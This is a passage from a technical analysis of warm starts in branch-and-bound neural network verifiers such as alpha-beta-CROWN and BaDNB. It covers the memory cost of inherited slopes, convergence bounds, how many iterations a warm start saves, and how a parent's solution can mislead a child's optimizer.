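Storing one slope per ReLU takes about 13 kilobytes per node on Base, as much as storing ρ in a decomposition verifier. The split multipliers add only four bytes per split. Even if all 208,000 branches of an average Base search were queued at once, their slopes would take about 2.6 gigabytes. Wang and colleagues' machine had 24 gigabytes of GPU memory and 64 gigabytes of main memory.

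The slopes behind the intermediate bounds can take far more. To compute the limits l and u for one ReLU, the verifier treats that ReLU's input as if it were the network's output and propagates a bound from there. Each of these bounds works best with its own slopes for all the earlier layers. Consider a network with six layers of 256 ReLUs, all unstable:

| How the verifier assigns slopes for intermediate bounds | Number of slopes | Memory per subproblem |
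|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes for every ReLU's limits | 1,966,080 | 7.9 MB |
| Shared among all ReLUs in the same layer | 7,680 | 31 KB |
| Same slopes as for the output bound | No extra slopes | 0 |

By Wang and colleagues' formula, a batch of 4,096 subproblems would need 32 gigabytes with separate slopes, so they share slopes within each layer. Fast-and-Complete went further and used the same slopes for the intermediate and final bounds. Sharing loosens the bounds because the same slope must be used for several objectives. auto_LiRPA also offers sharing within a layer, though it is off by default, and describes the loosening as slight.

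If the verifier computes intermediate bounds only at the root, children do not need these slopes. They inherit the limits l and u, which are the same for every node except at split ReLUs, so the verifier can store one copy for the whole tree. auto_LiRPA likewise optimizes only the last layer's bounds by default. If a verifier re-optimized the intermediate bounds at each child, it could be useful to store the slopes for those bounds too. In the six-layer example with sharing, that would increase storage per node from 6 to about 37 kilobytes.

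Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, identify slopes as the memory bottleneck in alpha-beta-CROWN's branch and bound. On a handwritten-digit network with layers of 256 ReLUs, they attribute about 1.5 gigabytes to slopes, compared with 1.5 megabytes for the network's weights, so splitting the weights between two GPUs saved no memory.

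In their measurements, peak memory grew from 212 megabytes with a batch of 512 to 1,537 megabytes with a batch of 4,096, or about 370 kilobytes for each additional subproblem. One slope per ReLU would account for only about 6 kilobytes of that, assuming six layers. The rest may include additional sets of slopes, gradients, Adam's averages and the coefficients of the backward pass, but a peak measurement does not separate these. A node needs most of this memory only while the optimizer is running.

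Memory use on a larger image classifier supports the same conclusion. The slopes took up more than 4 gigabytes, although the verifier proved the property at the root and never created a child, so storing values for inheritance cannot have been the cause. Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose dividing the slopes among several GPUs to make room for larger networks and batches.

A verifier can keep the slopes of waiting nodes in main memory instead of GPU memory and copy them back when it picks those nodes. For 1,024 Base nodes, this means moving about 13 megabytes, which takes roughly a millisecond at 10 gigabytes per second. Bounding that many nodes takes more than half a second at Beta-CROWN's average speed on Base, so the transfer would hardly slow the search.

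### Multi-neuron constraints

The triangle relaxation can miss relationships between ReLUs. In the toy network, the second ReLU's input is always 0.5 less than the first one's, so their outputs satisfy y₂ ≤ y₁. A verifier can add this constraint with a non-negative multiplier γ by adding γ(y₂ − y₁) to the objective, which gives (1 − γ)(y₁ − y₂) + 0.1. With γ = 1, the ReLU terms cancel and the bound is 0.1, which proves the property at the root without a split.

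*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) presents MN-BaB, a verifier that uses multi-neuron constraints and a dual solver that runs on a GPU. These constraints tighten the relaxation, which substantially reduces the number of splits needed for a proof.

A warm start also copies γ, together with the constraint it belongs to. Any constraint that holds at the parent also holds at the child, so the child can always use the inherited γ. Dropping it can lower the starting bound. Suppose the toy network's root stops at γ = 0.5 and a slope of 0.25, with a bound of −0.025. The verifier then splits the second ReLU. Both children start at −0.025 if they inherit both γ and the slope, but at −0.15 if they inherit only the slope.

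The extra constraints also affect the matching value for a new split multiplier, because the term γ(y₂ − y₁) changes the coefficients on both ReLUs' outputs. The verifier must compute the matching value from coefficients that include this term.

### Cutting planes from other branches

BICCOS, the extension of alpha-beta-CROWN described earlier, infers constraints from subproblems that the verifier has already proved. Suppose it has proved the toy network's subproblem in which both ReLUs are active. Any remaining counterexample must have at least one inactive ReLU, so the verifier can add this as a constraint everywhere else in the tree. The resulting bound holds only for inputs that could still violate the property, which is enough for the proof.

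A child can inherit the multiplier of any cut that its parent used. If the verifier found the cut only after optimizing the parent, the child has no multiplier to copy, but a new one can start at 0 without changing the starting bound. In the branch where the first ReLU is active, the cut above forces the second to be inactive. The verifier can then treat the second ReLU as split without creating another pair of children, but it needs an initial value for the new split multiplier.

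*Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou and colleagues, uses linear constraints to shrink the domain, and the parent's own linear bound can serve as one of them. If the toy network's root stopped at a slope of 0.5, its bound would be f(x) ≥ 0.25x − 0.15. This is positive for every x above 0.6, so the children would only have to search the inputs from −1 to 0.6. To use the bound as a constraint, the verifier has to store the bound's coefficients or recompute them from the inherited slopes.

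### Activations other than ReLU

GenBaB extends branch and bound to curved activations such as the sigmoid. The MATLAB interface also has options for these splits, with two branches by default. Splitting an activation's input z at a point p gives one child with z ≤ p and another with z ≥ p. Unlike a split ReLU, which becomes exactly linear, the activation is still curved in both children, so both still need bounding lines with adjustable parameters.

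In the child with the split constraint z ≥ p, the verifier adds β(p − z), which is never positive there. As in the ReLU version, this changes the coefficient on z, but it also adds a constant, βp.

A line that bounds the curve over the parent's whole interval also bounds it over either half. So a child that keeps its parent's lines and sets β to 0 starts at exactly the parent's bound, without needing a matching formula. But keeping the old lines gives up most of the benefit of splitting, because a shorter interval allows tighter lines. Once the verifier computes new lines, an inherited parameter may no longer describe the same line. For example, if the parameter is the point where a line touches the curve, that point may lie outside the child's interval, and the verifier has to move it inside. The child's starting bound can then be lower than its parent's.

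## How many optimizer iterations does a warm start save?

The saving depends on the child, the target bound and the step size. The BaDNB and Beta-CROWN papers do not measure it, so most of what is known comes from convergence theory and small examples. On the toy network, the optimizer proves both children of one split in 2 steps from a warm start and 10 from a cold start.

### What counts as a saved iteration

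For a given child subproblem, optimizer and target bound, the saving is the number of steps needed to reach the target from the default initialization minus the number needed from the parent's values. It can be negative. The natural target is any bound above 0, because that proves the child. If the child's relaxation is too loose to prove it, the target has to be another fixed value, such as a bound within 0.01 of the best one.

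A warm start that reaches the target bound sooner saves iterations only if the verifier stops there. A verifier that always runs 20 iterations, as Beta-CROWN did in 2021, does the same work from a warm or a cold start, though a good warm start gives it a tighter bound. Stopping after ten iterations without improvement also limits the saving, because a child that starts at its best bound still runs ten iterations.

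According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), T iterations require T full backward passes. A cold start can add one more. The tool in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) runs a complete CROWN pass to obtain its initial slopes, then repeats the backward pass at every optimization step. A child that copied its parent's slopes could skip the initial CROWN pass, which is about 5% of the passes in a 20-step run and a third of those in a 2-step run.

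Iteration counts from different optimizers are not comparable. Skipping one iteration of Gurobi's dual simplex method saves far more time than skipping one iteration of De Palma and colleagues' proximal solver. When they tried stopping the simplex method after the time taken by 400 proximal iterations, the bounds became much worse and the running time barely fell, because each simplex iteration takes so long.

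### What theory guarantees

For a concave dual function there is a standard bound on the number of steps, and the starting point enters it through a single number. Let R be the distance from the starting parameters to the nearest best ones, and let G be the largest length a supergradient can have. The optimizer takes steps of constant size s along the supergradient. If the current bound is below the best bound by some gap, concavity implies that one step changes the squared distance to the best parameters by at most

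−2s × gap + s²G²

Clipping a parameter back into its allowed range cannot increase that distance. The squared distance starts at R² and can never become negative, so adding up T steps gives

smallest gap so far ≤ R²/(2sT) + sG²/2

The first term shrinks as the optimizer runs, and it is smaller when the optimizer starts closer to the optimum. The second term is a floor set by the step size, so changing the starting point does not lower it.

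The best step size depends on what the verifier holds fixed:

| Held fixed | Best step size | Guarantee | Effect of halving R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target gap | gap/G² | (RG/gap)² steps | A quarter of the steps |
| Number of steps, T | R/(G√T) | Gap of RG/√T | Half the gap |

With R = 1 and G = 1, the optimizer is guaranteed to reach a target gap of 0.1 within 100 steps. Starting from half the distance reduces this to 25 steps. These are worst-case counts, and an actual run can be much shorter.

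The table also shows why a warm start may need a smaller step size. With 25 iterations, a cold start with R = 1 and G = 1 does best with a step size of 0.2, which guarantees a gap of at most 0.2. A warm start ten times closer to the optimum guarantees 0.101 with the same step size, and almost all of that is due to the floor. Reducing the step size to 0.02 lowers the guarantee to 0.02. De Palma and colleagues also used an initial step size ten times smaller for warm starts, but their solvers use Adam and a decreasing schedule, so the formula is only a rough guide to their choice.

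This theory covers the decomposition multiplier ρ. It also covers the split multipliers β when the slopes are fixed, because the bound is then concave in β, as Wang and colleagues show. With one hidden layer and fixed intermediate bounds, the propagated bound is also concave in the slopes. In a deeper network, the backward pass multiplies the slopes of successive layers, so the guarantee can fail.

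One new parameter can account for most of the distance to the optimum. Suppose the inherited slopes are together 0.1 away from their best values in the child, and the new split multiplier starts at 0 when its best value is 0.75. Then R² is 0.01 + 0.5625. Starting from perfect slopes would reduce the worst-case iteration count by less than 2%, whereas a good initial value for the multiplier would reduce it by up to 98%. In this case, starting the multiplier at the matching value derived earlier would help more than running more iterations at the parent.

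The starting bound is also a poor guide to how many iterations a warm start saves. De Palma and colleagues observe that each iteration improves the bound by less as the solver approaches the optimum. If a cold run's gap to the optimum after T steps is 1/√T, the gap is 0.2 after 25 steps and 0.1 after 100. A warm start that begins with a gap of 0.2 and then improves at the same rate reaches 0.1 after 75 steps. It saves only 25 of the 100 steps because it skips the ones where progress is fastest. It would save more if its parameters were also unusually close to the best ones, but this cannot be determined from the starting bound alone.

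The number of iterations saved also depends on how fast the solver converges. *First-Order Primal-Dual Repairs for Scalable Branch and Bound* (Pivi, Liu and Lodi, 2026) studies gradient-type solvers for mixed-integer problems in general, and proves that its lower bounds converge at least as fast as the solver's residual, which measures how far one more iteration would move the solution. For the basic solver, the error after t iterations shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. For an accelerated solver with restarts, it often shrinks by a constant factor per iteration once the solver is near a solution. If that factor is 0.9, halving the starting error saves about seven iterations, whether the run would have taken 20 or 200.

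### How a large first step wastes a good start

Adam makes the step-size problem worse when the verifier resets the optimizer at each child. Its step is s × m/√v, where s is the learning rate and m and v are running averages of the gradient and of its square. On the first step after a reset, every parameter with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by about the full learning rate.

These moves add up over many parameters. If 1,000 slopes have non-zero gradients and the learning rate is 0.1, the first step has length 0.1 × √1000, or about 3.2. A child that starts at a distance of 1 from its best slopes can end up farther away after one step. At a rate of 0.01, the first step has length 0.32.

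The optimizer then needs time to recover, because Adam's average still contains the first gradient. The toy network's root shows this on a single slope. Its bound is −|α − 0.25| − 0.15. Suppose α starts at 0.26, almost at the best value, and Adam uses its usual averaging constants (0.9 and 0.999) with a rate of 0.1 and no decay:

| Step | Slope | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.260 | −0.160 |
| 1 | 0.160 | −0.240 |
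| 2 | 0.165 | −0.235 |
| 3 | 0.205 | −0.195 |
| 4 | 0.263 | −0.163 |
| 5 | 0.282 | −0.182 |
| 6 | 0.276 | −0.176 |
| 7 | 0.252 | −0.152 |

After the first step the gradient changes sign, but the old and new gradients nearly cancel in Adam's running average, so the second step moves back only 5% as far as the first step moved. Adam takes seven steps to improve on the starting bound, so a verifier that stores the best bound keeps the −0.160 but still wastes six iterations. At a learning rate of 0.01, one step would have reached the best slope.

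### Splitting the toy network's second ReLU

A split on the second ReLU shows savings in both directions. As before, the parent has optimized the first ReLU's slope to 0.25, and the first ReLU keeps its intermediate bounds of −1 and 1. The new split multiplier starts at 0 in both children. Its gradient is negative throughout the runs below, so clipping keeps it at 0 and only the slope α changes. The children's bounds are:

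- inactive child: 0.1 − α
- active child: 0.6 − (1 − α), which equals α − 0.4

The optimizer takes fixed steps of 0.1. Because the gradient keeps the same sign and size throughout each run, Adam and plain gradient ascent behave identically.

| Child | Start | Starting slope | Starting bound | Steps to a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Warm | 0.25 | −0.15 | 2 |
| Inactive | Cold | 1 | −0.90 | 10 |
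| Active | Warm | 0.25 | −0.15 | 2 |
| Active | Cold | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

From the warm start, both children's bounds rise from −0.15 to −0.05 and then to 0.05. As they do, the inactive child's slope falls to 0.05 and the active child's rises to 0.45. From the cold start, the inactive child needs a tenth step because its bound is exactly 0 after nine, which does not satisfy the strict inequality.

For the active child, the warm start takes two steps and the cold start takes none, because the default slope happens to be the best one. In total, the two children take 4 steps warm and 10 cold. If the verifier optimizes both in one batch and waits for the slower one, the comparison is 2 steps against 10, because proving the active child immediately doesn't shorten the cold start's wait.

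Keeping the better of the two starts for each child, as suggested earlier, would take 0 steps for the active child and 2 for the inactive one, but it would require an extra pass per child.

The worst-case formula overstates these counts. In the inactive child, the best slope is 0 and the best bound is 0.1, so a proof needs a gap below 0.1. For the slope alone, G is 1, and R is 1 from the cold start and 0.25 from the warm start. The formula then gives 100 steps from the cold start and about 6 from the warm start, but the actual counts are 10 and 2. With a single slope, every gradient points directly at the best value, and the count grows in proportion to the distance. The formula grows with the square of the distance because it allows for problems with many parameters, where most of a step may be perpendicular to the direction of the best values.

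In the same example with a budget of five steps, the warm start proves both children. The cold start leaves the inactive child with a bound of −0.40, so the verifier has to split that child and bound the two subproblems this adds to the tree.

### Children that no number of iterations can prove

Many nodes in a search tree have a best bound below 0, so optimizing them to convergence is wasted work from either a warm or a cold start. For these nodes, the useful measure is how soon the verifier can detect that the bound will stay below 0.

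Pivi and colleagues stop bounding a node early in this situation. Their method computes a safe lower bound, and it also moves the solver's current solution toward the interior of the allowed region to get a point that satisfies all the relaxation's constraints. The objective value at that point is an upper limit on any bound the relaxation could give. If it is no higher than the value of the best solution found so far, further iterations cannot eliminate the node, so the solver can branch immediately.

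In verification, the corresponding threshold is 0. The toy network's root has such a point. At x = 0, the relaxation allows the first ReLU to output 0 and the second to output 0.25, which gives a value of −0.15. Finding this point would show that further changes to the slope could not prove the property. Evaluating the real network at x = 0 would not show this, because its output there is 0.1.

This suggests that a child could also inherit the parent's minimizing point. If that point satisfies the child's constraints, the child's best bound cannot exceed the value there. When the verifier splits the toy network's *first* ReLU without tightening the other bounds, the point above satisfies the constraints of both children, so the verifier could skip both optimization runs and go straight to the next split. Dual values alone cannot justify that shortcut, however good they are. The check takes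 little time, but it requires a point that satisfies the whole relaxation, which a fast dual verifier does not normally construct.

### From iterations to running time

A verifier's total time is roughly the number of nodes multiplied by the time per node, and the optimizer accounts for only part of the time per node. By the earlier estimate, removing every iteration of De Palma and colleagues' proximal solver would cut the time per node by about a third on the Base network and a half on Deep. Halving the iterations would then save about a sixth on Base and a quarter on Deep.

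Batching can prevent a warm start from saving time even when it reduces the average number of iterations. Wang and colleagues pick 1,024 subproblems at a time on these networks, so the GPU bounds 2,048 children together. If each child independently has a 0.1% chance of needing the full iteration budget, the probability that at least one does is about 87%. If the loop runs until every child has finished, a warm start that helps the typical child will rarely shorten the batch's running time. To benefit from the average saving, the verifier would have to remove finished children during the run or replace them with new ones.

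Fewer iterations per node can also be the wrong goal, as shown by De Palma and colleagues' comparison of a fixed iteration budget with BaDNB's changing one. Each cell gives the mean time per property, the mean number of subproblems and the time per subproblem, calculated from the other two.

| Budget | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 329 s; 97,219; 3.4 ms | 230 s; 43,953; 5.2 ms | 11.4 s; 534; 21 ms |
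| Changing | 309 s; 38,497; 8.0 ms | 166 s; 11,259; 15 ms | 10.5 s; 368; 29 ms |

On Wide, the changing budget almost tripled the time per subproblem but still reduced total time by 28%, because the tree was about a quarter of the size. Similarly, a verifier with a good warm start can either stop earlier at each node or run just as long and split less. Measuring only the iterations saved would miss the benefit of fewer splits.

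### Direct comparisons of warm and cold starts

Neither De Palma and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report a test that changes only the child's starting values, though a thesis or a developer's benchmarks may contain one.

Bosman and colleagues come closest to measuring this saving, because they compare paired runs of the same solver on the same problem. But their warm starts come from separate problems, and they report seconds instead of iterations, so their speedups do not predict how many optimizer steps a child node would save.

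Bosman and colleagues' results show how a few hard problems can distort a comparison of average running times. For pairs of robust problems on the smallest network, the baseline took 538 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 859, and the warm start took 16 seconds with a standard deviation of 75. When the warm start came from a different network, the baseline timed out at 3,600 seconds on 12 of the 133 targets, and those 12 account for a third of its mean. Bosman and colleagues describe gains and losses among the remaining pairs as fairly evenly balanced.

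Selection is also a problem. The baseline timed out on 474 problems, and the experimental setup pairs each of these with the nearest radius that the solver had solved. The results list only 191 such pairs, and the warm start solved all of them. Some timed-out problems may have had no solved radius to start from, but pairs that timed out a second time also appear to be missing. If so, the list includes only successes and can't be used to calculate a success rate.

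### A fair test

A test should compare warm and cold starts on the same nodes. If each start runs its own search, the trees soon diverge, and the warm start's nodes may be easier or harder on average than the cold start's. A researcher could instead record one search, saving each node's splits, intermediate bounds and parent values, and then replay every node from each start. The recorded tree still depends on the start that produced it, because proving a node removes all its descendants. It would be safer to record one tree with each start and replay both trees from both starts.

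Comparing only the parent's values with the default rule would leave an important question open. The benefit might come from having any optimized slopes at all, and the root's slopes would then do almost as well with no storage per node. Four starts would separate these effects in a verifier like alpha-beta-CROWN:

| Start | Slopes | Earlier split multipliers | New split multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
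| Cold | Default rule | 0 | 0 |
| Root | Root's optimized slopes | 0 | 0 |
| Parent | Parent's | Parent's | 0 |
| Parent with matching value | Parent's | Parent's | Chosen to reproduce the parent's coefficient where possible |

The researcher needs to tune the step size and decay separately for each start, using properties left out of the final comparison. All four starts should have the same stopping rule and iteration limit.

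With fixed intermediate bounds, a linear-programming solver can compute the best bound that any of the starts could reach, which gives them a common target. If this best bound is above 0, the optimizer can prove the child, and the test would count steps to a bound above 0. Otherwise, the child needs another split, and the test would count steps to within a chosen distance of the best bound. Runs that miss the target within the limit must stay in the results as "more than the limit", so medians and full distributions would be more informative than means.

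The test should report results by depth, because deeper nodes start from the results of more optimization runs. Most of the nodes in a whole-tree average would be deep, so the average might not show a loss near the root.

The layer of the split also matters because it determines which coefficients and relaxations change. With fixed intermediate bounds, a split changes the coefficients that the backward pass computes for earlier layers. A split in the first hidden layer leaves the coefficients on every other hidden layer unchanged, while a split in the last one can change nearly all of them. If the verifier recomputes intermediate bounds, the split also changes the relaxations in later layers. Reporting the savings by layer would show whether inherited slopes are worth keeping after both kinds of change.

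Replaying nodes cannot show how a warm start changes the search tree, so the test also needs complete searches on the same hardware. It should record total time, nodes, iterations, timeouts and peak memory, and the total time should include storing and copying the parent's values. With the same time limit for every starting method, a verifier could use the iterations it saves for more splits or tighter bounds, whichever proves more properties.

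## When does the parent's solution mislead the child's optimizer?

An inherited solution can mislead a child's optimizer in six ways:

- The split moves the best parameters far from the parent's.
- A slope holds a value that the parent never used.
- The optimizer gets stuck at a poor stationary point.
- Momentum or a shrunken step size carries over from the parent.
- The child contains no inputs at all.
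- Errors build up because every node stops early.

In these cases, the optimizer wastes iterations or leaves the bound so loose that the verifier has to split again. The proof is still sound, because every allowed setting gives a valid bound.

The papers on these verifiers don't measure how often a warm start goes wrong, but they report experiments on infeasible children, joint optimization and the value of optimizing slopes. The small examples below come from the mathematics alone.

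### A split can move the best slope a long way

A split adds only one constraint, but the best parameters can change sharply. In the toy network, the best slope for the first ReLU is a compromise between the two ends of the box, because raising the slope lowers the bound at x = −1 and reducing it lowers the bound at x = 1. When the split changes another ReLU's line, one end may no longer affect the bound, and the best slope moves to 0 or 1.

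The second ReLU's upper line has slope s = 0.25. Before the split, the linear bound has coefficient α − s on x, so the best slope is α = s. Splitting the second ReLU changes its line's slope to 0 in the inactive child, where the best α is 0, and to 1 in the active child, where the best α is 1. The parent's α is therefore s away from the inactive child's best value and 1 − s away from the active child's. These distances add up to 1 for every s, so the parent's α cannot be close to both.

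A cold start from 1 has the same total distance, 0 for one child and 1 for the other.

This can be detected from the optimizer's path, because an affected slope moves in the same direction at every iteration and is still moving when the iterations run out. With the current MATLAB defaults, a slope can move only about 0.32 in a child's 50 iterations, but the active child needs a move of 0.75 to reach its best bound. Covering that distance would take an initial learning rate of about 0.024 instead of 0.01. However, Adam's first step would then push every slope that was already right 2.4 times as far off. A verifier could limit this effect by raising the rate only for slopes whose gradient has kept its sign for several iterations, which requires a small counter for each slope.

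### Slopes that the parent never used

A slope has no effect on the bound while its ReLU's coefficient is negative, so its gradient is zero and the parent's optimizer does not tune it. The stored slope may therefore be the root's default or a value tuned for an earlier ancestor.

Adam can also move a slope after its gradient has vanished, because its running average still contains the old gradients. If those gradients were steady, the slope moves by a total of about nine more full steps, or about 0.09 at a learning rate of 0.01.

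A stale slope does no harm until a split in a later layer makes the coefficient on that neuron positive. Suppose part of a network contributes 0.5h − ReLU(h − 0.25) to the output, where h = ReLU(x), x lies in [−1, 1], and nothing else depends on x. The outer ReLU's input lies between −0.25 and 0.75, so its upper line is 0.75h. In the parent, the contribution is therefore at least 0.5h − 0.75h = −0.25h. Because the coefficient on h is negative, the verifier uses h's upper line, which gives a lower bound of −0.25. It doesn't use h's lower line, so the slope of that line stays at its default value of 1.

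If the verifier makes the outer ReLU inactive, the contribution becomes 0.5h and the coefficient turns positive. The lower bound on the contribution depends on the slope:

| Slope for h in the inactive child | Lower bound on the contribution |
|---|---|
| 1 (stale) | −0.50 |
| 0.68 (after 50 iterations at the current rate) | −0.34 |
| 0 (best) | 0 |

The child's bound starts below its parent's −0.25 and is still below it when the budget ends. A cold start would also use a slope of 1, so it would begin from the same bound. The inherited slope is worse than the default only if optimization at an ancestor moved it for a reason that no longer applies. But the learning rate is set low below the root on the assumption that inherited slopes are nearly right, which is false for a stale slope.

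This cannot happen in the last hidden layer, where the coefficients are the output weights and never change sign. In earlier layers, the verifier can detect it by storing the sign of each coefficient from the parent's final pass. This takes one bit per ReLU, or about 0.4 kilobytes per node on the Base network. In the child's first pass, the verifier flags any coefficient that has changed from negative to positive and resets that ReLU's slope. Because a coefficient depends only on later layers, the verifier can reset slopes as it works backward, without a second pass.

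The default value may be wrong too, as it is here, so the flagged slopes also need larger steps. This test also misses the jump described earlier, because the first ReLU's coefficient in the toy network is 1 in the parent and in both children.

### Non-concavity can trap an inherited slope

With more than one hidden layer, the bound may not be concave in the slopes, so the optimizer can stop at a suboptimal point.

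Take a network that contains ReLU(ReLU(x) − 0.5), with x in [−1, 1]. Let α₁ be the inner ReLU's slope and α₂ the outer one's. The two lower lines give α₂(α₁x − 0.5). Suppose the terms in x from the rest of the network cancel in the parent but add up to −0.5x in the child, because the split changed another ReLU's line. Apart from constants, the bounds are:

- parent: −α₁α₂ − 0.5α₂
- child: −|α₁α₂ − 0.5| − 0.5α₂

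The parent's bound is best when α₂ = 0. The parent's optimizer starts with both slopes at the default of 1 and finishes with α₂ at 0 and α₁ close to 0. The child's bound is best when α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0.5, where it equals −0.25.

From the inherited slopes, the child's bound starts at −0.5 and stays there however many iterations the optimizer runs. The gradient for α₁ is proportional to α₂, which is 0, so α₁ does not move. The gradient for α₂ is α₁ − 0.5, which is negative, so clipping holds α₂ at 0.

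A cold start from slopes of 1 begins much lower, at −1.0. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, Adam raises the bound to about −0.26 within 20 steps. A verifier that computed both starting bounds and continued from the higher one would choose the trapped start. To choose correctly, it would have to run both for several iterations, which doubles the work during those iterations.

The run itself shows no reliable sign of this trap, because the bound is steady and every gradient is either zero or blocked by clipping, as it would be at a true optimum. The verifier can instead check a sample of nodes with a linear-programming solver. The best slopes and split multipliers can match the linear program's optimum, so a large gap between the optimizer's bound and the solver's means that the optimizer stopped too soon.

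The decomposition dual q(ρ) is concave and has no such trap. A poor starting ρ slows the solver, but with suitable step sizes it still approaches the best bound. If the slopes are stuck, one backward pass can convert them into a ρ with the same bound, as De Palma and colleagues proved, and the decomposition solver can continue from there. In this example, the converted ρ is 0 at both ReLUs. The two copies of at least one activation disagree whichever minimizing corners the solver picks, so it keeps updating ρ. Switching solvers would require a second implementation and perhaps hundreds of slower iterations, so it makes sense only for nodes that seem stuck.

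Jointly optimizing the intermediate bounds is a second source of non-concavity, because l and u then also depend on adjustable parameters. Wang and colleagues tested whether it was still worthwhile. With both slopes and split multipliers optimized, the mean times were:

| Intermediate bounds | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without joint optimization | 139.8 s | 91.0 s | 5.2 s |
| With joint optimization | 118.2 s | 78.3 s | 5.7 s |

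Tighter bounds outweighed any loss from poor stationary points on Base and Wide. On Deep, joint optimization made the verifier slightly slower, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its extra work on easy properties. For these networks, they computed the intermediate bounds only at the root, so this second kind of non-concavity did not arise in the children. But if the root's optimization stopped at a poor point, every node in the tree would use the looser intermediate bounds.

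### Momentum and step sizes from the parent

An optimizer stores other state besides the parameters, such as Adam's running averages of past gradients. If a verifier copied these averages to the child, they would still point in the direction that improved the parent's bound.

Suppose the toy network's root uses a constant learning rate of 0.01. After 50 iterations, its slope has fallen from 1 to 0.5 and is still falling, so Adam's average gradient has settled at about −1. The verifier then splits the second ReLU. The inactive child needs a lower slope, so the inherited momentum helps. The active child's gradient is +1, so Adam's average after k steps is 1 − 2 × 0.9^k, which stays negative for six steps. The slope moves the wrong way during those steps and does not get back to 0.5 until about step 14.

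This problem shows up as a bound that falls for several iterations at the start of many children and then recovers. Resetting the averages fixes it but brings back the full-length first step described earlier. A compromise would be to reset the average gradient and keep the average squared gradient. If the new gradients are about as large as the old ones, the first step would then be a tenth of the learning rate. However, the verifier would have to store one more number per parameter, and new split multipliers would still start without a history.

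A shrunken step size can do more lasting damage. If it starts at 0.01, falls by 2% per iteration and is never reset, all the steps add up to 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. A slope could then move by at most 0.5 over the whole branch, however many splits followed.

De Palma and colleagues avoid both problems in their search trees by restarting the schedule and using no momentum. The MATLAB defaults are also consistent with a restart. The root's rate for slopes falls from 0.1 to about 0.013 over its 100 iterations, which is close to a child's initial rate of 0.01, and each child's run has its own schedule.

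### A child with no inputs

When splits contradict each other, the child's bound can rise without limit as the split multipliers grow. Since the parent's multipliers were finite, they may be far from values that would reveal the contradiction.

How far the split multipliers must grow depends on how narrowly the constraints conflict. Suppose one split requires x ≤ 0 and another requires x ≥ 0.01. Adding the same amount β to both multipliers adds βx + β(0.01 − x) = 0.01β to the bound. If the bound was −1, β has to exceed 100 before the verifier can drop the child. With the current defaults, a split multiplier can move by at most 1.59 per node, so passing 100 would take more than 60 generations.

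Wider conflicts are much easier to find. In the toy network's contradictory child, where x < 0 and x ≥ 0.5, the bound starts at −0.15 and exceeds 0 once the inherited multiplier rises from 0.25 to just above 0.4. At an initial rate of 0.05, this takes four iterations. The verifier can then discard the child without a separate check that it is empty.

A bound that keeps rising at a steady rate as two or more multipliers grow together is a sign that the child is infeasible. Wang and colleagues point out that a lower bound above a known upper bound proves infeasibility, but that an optimizer that stops early may miss this. The infeasible child then stays in the tree as an unnecessary node.

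Xu and colleagues' verifier fell back to linear programming when the list of unproved subproblems reached 12,000. If the solver proved a subproblem or found it infeasible, the verifier checked its parent next. If the parent was also proved or infeasible, the verifier could discard everything below it. Each check takes far longer than computing an optimized bound, so they reserved these checks for searches that had stalled.

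For the test in which De Palma and colleagues computed an upper limit on each subproblem's output, the effect on the search was as follows:

| Network | Subproblems without and with the test | Mean time without and with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 166,478 → 146,700 | 809 s → 823 s |
| Wide | 80,704 → 67,496 | 499 s → 524 s |
| Deep | 18,140 → 15,443 | 207 s → 234 s |

The number of subproblems fell by 12% to 16%, but this probably overstates how many infeasible nodes the test removed. The test takes extra time at each node, so the verifier also visits fewer nodes on properties that time out.

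A remedy that needs less computation would be to double the growing multipliers together while the bound keeps improving. Going from 1 to more than 100 takes seven doublings, and each needs one bound evaluation.

Inheritance can also help with infeasible subproblems. Every descendant of an infeasible node is infeasible too, so multipliers that grew at the parent can continue growing at the child. A cold start resets them to 0 at each child, and they might never reach 100 within the iteration budget.

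### Errors that build up with depth

At most nodes, the optimizer stops before it converges, and the children start from its unconverged parameters. Whether the error grows depends on how far and in which direction each split moves the best parameters.

Suppose each optimizer run ends at 90% of its starting distance from the best parameters, and each split moves those parameters by 0.2. If all the moves point the same way, a child whose parent started at distance e starts at distance 0.9e + 0.2, which approaches 2 over successive generations. If a cold start is always at distance 1, the warm start is closer for the first six generations below a converged root and farther away after that.

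If each move is at right angles to the existing error, the squares of the distances add instead. The starting distance then levels off at about 0.46, and the warm start stays closer at every depth. In a network with thousands of parameters, splits in different places may well move the best values in unrelated directions, but these papers do not measure whether they do. Slopes are also limited to the range from 0 to 1, while split multipliers and ρ have no such limit.

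With Lagrangian decomposition, the child's starting bound cannot fall below its parent's, even as the error in ρ grows. Instead, the error can keep the solver from reaching further improvements. To check for this, a verifier could run many extra iterations on a few nodes at several depths. If the extra iterations improve the bound more at greater depths, errors are probably accumulating.

BaDNB's growing iteration budget also corrects some of the inherited error, although that is not its purpose.

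Another option is to run the optimizer for much longer near the root, where there are few nodes and many descendants benefit. The first five levels contain at most 31 nodes, so running 1,000 iterations at each would take at most 31,000, less than 1% of the roughly four million that Beta-CROWN uses on an average Base property. The same policy would be wasteful on the Deep network, where 41 branches take about 820 iterations in total, fewer than the policy would use at the root alone. The verifier would therefore need an early sign that a property is hard, such as a very low root bound, before using this policy.

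### Which remedies verifiers use

Some remedies address a particular cause, while others limit the damage from any bad starting point. The last column shows what the verifiers' papers and documentation describe, so their code may do more.

| Remedy | Cost | Described use |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the best iteration's values | Copying the parameters when the bound improves | auto_LiRPA, by default |
| Keep the higher of the parent's and child's bounds | One comparison | None |
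| Compute warm and cold starting bounds and continue from the higher | One extra pass | None |
| Reset only the affected slopes | One stored bit per ReLU | None |
| Enlarge the first steps | Disturbs values that were already good | None; De Palma and colleagues reduce them |
| Test for infeasible children | A linear program or a second bound | Xu and colleagues; De Palma and colleagues in some tests |
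| Increase the iteration budget during the search | More time per node | BaDNB |

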